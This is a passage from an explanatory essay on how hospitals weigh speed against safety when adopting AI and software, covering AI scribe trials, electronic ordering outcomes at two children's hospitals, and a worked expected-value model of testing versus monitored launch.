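The gain was larger in a University of Wisconsin trial with 66 clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned them to get access to the ambient AI software at week 1, 7 or 13, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) summarizes the results as 21 fewer minutes a day on notes, 30 fewer minutes of work outside working hours, and 20% less burnout. Consultant360 reports that professional fulfillment did not improve significantly. The software company did not fund the trial, according to the slides in Afshar and Baumann (2026), *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*.

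The largest study, published in JAMA in April 2026, falls between the two but was not randomized. It compared more than 1,800 AI scribe users at five institutions with 6,770 non-users. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and had half an extra visit a week, with no significant change in work outside hours. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) randomized 45 clinicians, too few to detect an effect of this size.

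The relief from burnout looks smaller in research with a comparison group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell by a quarter, from 51.9% to 38.8%, after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no comparison group. The UCLA trial found an improvement of about 7% in burnout scores. The two figures measure different things, but people may also report feeling better simply because their employer has given them something new. In Duke's trial, described in *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 volunteers tried two tools in turn. One saved about three more minutes a day than the other, but the trial didn't compare either with using no AI. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence as limited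 and finds that a new study could plausibly show no effect on burnout.

The notes also contain errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes. AI models proposed errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31% of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultation took place by telephone. In one of those calls, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible.

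Fox and colleagues, who run a company that evaluates AI, acknowledge that the error rate depends heavily on their method. Between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled contained an error, depending on how strictly reviewers had to judge. The rate also means little unless we know how often doctors make mistakes in their own notes. A Veterans Health Administration study had 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians write notes from the same five recorded visits. Blinded raters scored the human notes higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), but those clinicians may have had more time to write than they would between patients.

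Before its trial began, the University of Wisconsin ran an implementation phase with a dashboard that tracked how often clinicians used the tool and whether the diagnosis codes in their notes were correct. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a change to the note template cut the accuracy of those codes from 79% to 35%. Accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and retrained users. Wrong codes can cause billing errors and misleading records, and a hospital without the dashboard might not have noticed the drop for months. After the trial, the university's health system expanded from 66 licenses to more than 600 and kept monitoring.

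A clinic that waited a year for the trial results on note-taking tools lost perhaps a quarter of an hour per clinician per day, and its most exhausted doctors went without some relief. That harm matters because burnout can drive doctors out of medicine. But none of the trials measured whether patients got healthier, so the evidence doesn't show that waiting caused any deaths.

### Electronic ordering at two children's hospitals

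The same kind of software can help one hospital and harm another. In the 2000s, many hospitals replaced paper orders for drugs and tests with electronic ordering. Like a sepsis alert or an AI scribe, electronic ordering changed how staff treated patients from the day it went live, though it was not AI. Yong Han and colleagues (2005) studied the change at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, and Christopher Longhurst and colleagues (2010) at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford. Both hospitals bought their systems from Cerner.

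| | Pittsburgh | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Went live | October 2002 | November 2007 |
| Patients studied | 1,942 children transferred from elsewhere | All 97,495 discharges |
| Period before | 13 months | Almost 7 years |
| Period after | 5 months | 18 months |
| Death rate before | 2.80% | 1.01% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% | 0.72% |

The death rate more than doubled in Pittsburgh. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 children who arrived after the change would have died, but 36 did. At Stanford, the statistically adjusted death rate fell by 20%, and Longhurst and colleagues estimated that this meant 36 fewer deaths in 18 months.

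Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital over in six days. Before the change, staff could order drugs for a very sick child who was still on the way. The new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and someone had registered the admission. Entering an order took a minute or two instead of a few seconds, which kept doctors and nurses away from the bed. The hospital also moved the intensive care unit's drugs to a central pharmacy, so nurses could no longer take them directly.

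Stanford had the advantages of going later. Han and colleagues had published their account two years before Stanford's launch, and Stanford modified its software for local use. Speed may explain less, because Longhurst and colleagues also divide their data at a single month, which suggests that Stanford switched over quickly too. Pittsburgh's staff would have found its worst problem, the ban on advance orders, if they had rehearsed the arrival of one transferred child, however fast the rollout. Going ward by ward would not have removed the fault, but it would have exposed fewer children to it before someone fixed it.

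Results from Seattle Children's Hospital support this reading. The hospital installed electronic ordering from the same company, and Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found that mortality in its intensive care unit was 4.2% in the 13 months before and 3.5% in the 13 months after, a difference that could be due to chance. Installing the product did not necessarily raise or lower mortality.

Before-and-after studies cannot establish how much of the change in deaths the software caused. Pittsburgh compared the 13 months before the launch, which covered every season, with the five months after it, which ran through the winter. Children tend to have more serious respiratory infections in winter, and staff were still learning the software during those five months. Stanford had started a rapid response team for deteriorating patients in 2005, and a separate study attributed an 18% fall in mortality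 to that team, so deaths were already declining before electronic ordering. The hospitals could have measured the software's effect better by switching wards over in random order, as Wisconsin later did with its clinicians.

Taken at face value, the Pittsburgh study implies that haste led to the deaths of about 21 children in five months. If Longhurst and colleagues are right, Stanford's system saved about 24 patients a year, so about 24 more patients died in each year that Stanford went without it. Neither number is reliable, but a hospital leader who looks at only one of the studies will see the harm from haste or from delay, but not both.

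### A five-year example

A simple calculation shows how to weigh the two. Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that it could use for five years. There is a 60% chance that the tool works and does 100 units of good a year, and a 40% chance that it does *h* units of harm a year. A unit might be one patient spared a serious complication. One year of testing or monitoring costs 40 units, because the staff who do it could have been helping patients, and it reveals which kind of tool the hospital has. The hospital has three options:

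- **Launch without monitoring.** The tool runs for five years whatever it does, so the expected value is 5 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4*h*) = 300 − 2*h*.
- **Launch with monitoring.** The hospital takes its chances for a year and then switches off a bad tool. The expected value is (60 − 0.4*h*) + (4 × 60) − 40 = 260 − 0.4*h*.
- **Test before launch.** Patients get nothing for a year, and then only a good tool goes live. The expected value is (4 × 60) − 40 = 200.

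| Harm a year from a bad tool (*h*) | Launch without monitoring | Launch with monitoring | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **280** | 256 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | **220** | 200 |
| 200 | −100 | 180 | **200** |

The hospital should launch without monitoring if *h* is below 25, launch with monitoring if it is between 25 and 150, and test first if it is above 150. Testing first is better than an unmonitored launch once *h* passes 50, which is only half the yearly benefit of a good tool. People who argue from fear of obsolescence tend to present a choice between adopting now and waiting, which leaves out launching with monitoring, the best option when *h* is between 25 and 150.

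A tool that drafts letters probably belongs at the bottom of the range, and a chatbot that advises people with eating disorders near the top. Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is the greater risk implies that *h* is small compared with the benefit, which may be true of some military tools.

The other numbers matter as much as *h*. If good evidence from elsewhere, such as a trial like MASAI, raises the chance that the tool works from 60% to 95%, testing first is best only when *h* exceeds 1,900, and even monitoring is worthwhile only once *h* reaches 200. A Swedish region with the trial's equipment is in roughly this position, but for a hospital buying an untried product, the chance is still 60% or lower.

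An emergency also favors speed. Suppose a pandemic triples the benefit of a good tool in the first year, to 300 units. Launching with monitoring is then worth 380 − 0.4*h* and testing first is still worth 200, so the hospital should test first only if *h* is above 450.

Faster testing has the opposite effect. For some models, a silent test might take only about three months. If the test costs the same 40 units and reveals as much as a year of monitoring, testing first is worth 4.75 × 60 − 40 = 245 and becomes the best choice once *h* passes 37.5. A hospital that wants to adopt AI quickly therefore has good reason to invest in quick tests.

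### When monitoring fails or the harm lasts

The case for launching with monitoring depends on the hospital noticing a bad tool and switching it off. Organizations often fail to do this, as with Epic's original sepsis model and NEDA's chatbot.

Suppose monitoring catches only some bad tools, and the ones it misses run for all five years. If it catches 80% of them, launching with monitoring is the best option only when *h* is between about 31 and 83, instead of between 25 and 150. If it catches half, launching with monitoring is never better than both alternatives. All three options are worth 200 when *h* is 50, and at any other value one of the others does better. A leader who promises to build oversight after launch is assuming that it will catch more than half of bad tools. If the organization has no analyst and nobody with authority to stop the tool, it should decide as if there were no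 monitoring.

Some harm also continues after the tool is gone. A charity that dismisses its counselors when it launches a chatbot cannot get them back by switching the chatbot off. If the harm continues at the same rate for all five years whatever the hospital does, launching with monitoring is worth 260 − 2*h*. That is 40 less than launching without it, because the monitoring costs money and changes nothing. The choice is then between launching without monitoring and testing first, and testing first is better once *h* is above 50. Keeping the old service running for a while alongside the new tool makes the harm easier to undo, which can be worth more than better monitoring.

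Doctors' skills may also be slow to return once lost. Sánchez reviews the evidence from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when AI flagged suspicious spots and in 40.4% when it didn't. In another study, after doctors began using such AI routinely, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the drop, and nobody knows how long the loss would last. If the loss is real, a tool that works well can still leave patients worse off when it is down than they were before it was adopted.

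Adding up units lets a benefit to one patient make up for harm to another, but the people who bear the risk often have no say in the choice. Participants in a randomized trial normally get an explanation and can refuse, whereas patients in a hospital that launches an untested model usually don't know it is there. A hospital might reasonably require more evidence before exposing them than it would if only the total mattered.

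### Are safety-critical fields slow by nature?

If hospitals and agencies always adopted technology slowly, haste would seldom be a problem and the fear of sudden obsolescence would be misplaced. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue something close to this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and from adoption, and they expect adoption to be only as fast as people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working.

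Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is even slower in safety-critical work, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of predictive models to make decisions about people, such as whom to release before trial, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also cite Epic's sepsis model as a reason for caution.

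The adoption data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view for predictive AI, which was about as common in American hospitals in 2025 as in 2024, but fit it poorly for generative AI, which spread quickly over the same year. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), a trial registration, calls note-taking the fastest-growing use of generative AI in health care. Use of the Pentagon's chatbot platform grew very fast, though Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their argument.

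Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that buying a tool is different from using it, and the scribe studies support them. UCLA's physicians used their scribes in about a third of visits, and only 32% of the users in the JAMA study relied on one for more than half of their visits. At Wisconsin, the typical clinician used the tool for about 65% of eligible notes, but only after the university had redesigned templates, trained people and tracked usage. Even organizations that buy AI quickly seem to get its full benefit about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

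Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit is less reassuring about harm, because some tools can affect patients without anyone changing their habits. Once a hospital switches on a sepsis model in its record system, the model scores every patient. When a benefits office starts ranking applications by software, the order in which families get help changes that day. Purchasing reviews, staff training and regulators used to slow such changes, but a software update can avoid most of them, and an agency can waive its own rules. The speed limit therefore depends on checks that people have to maintain, and a leader who treats those checks as obstacles can remove them.

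Moving slowly also doesn't guarantee safety. A hospital has good reason to spend a year testing a model on its own patients, but taking three years to replace a model that Epic itself has improved on benefits no one.
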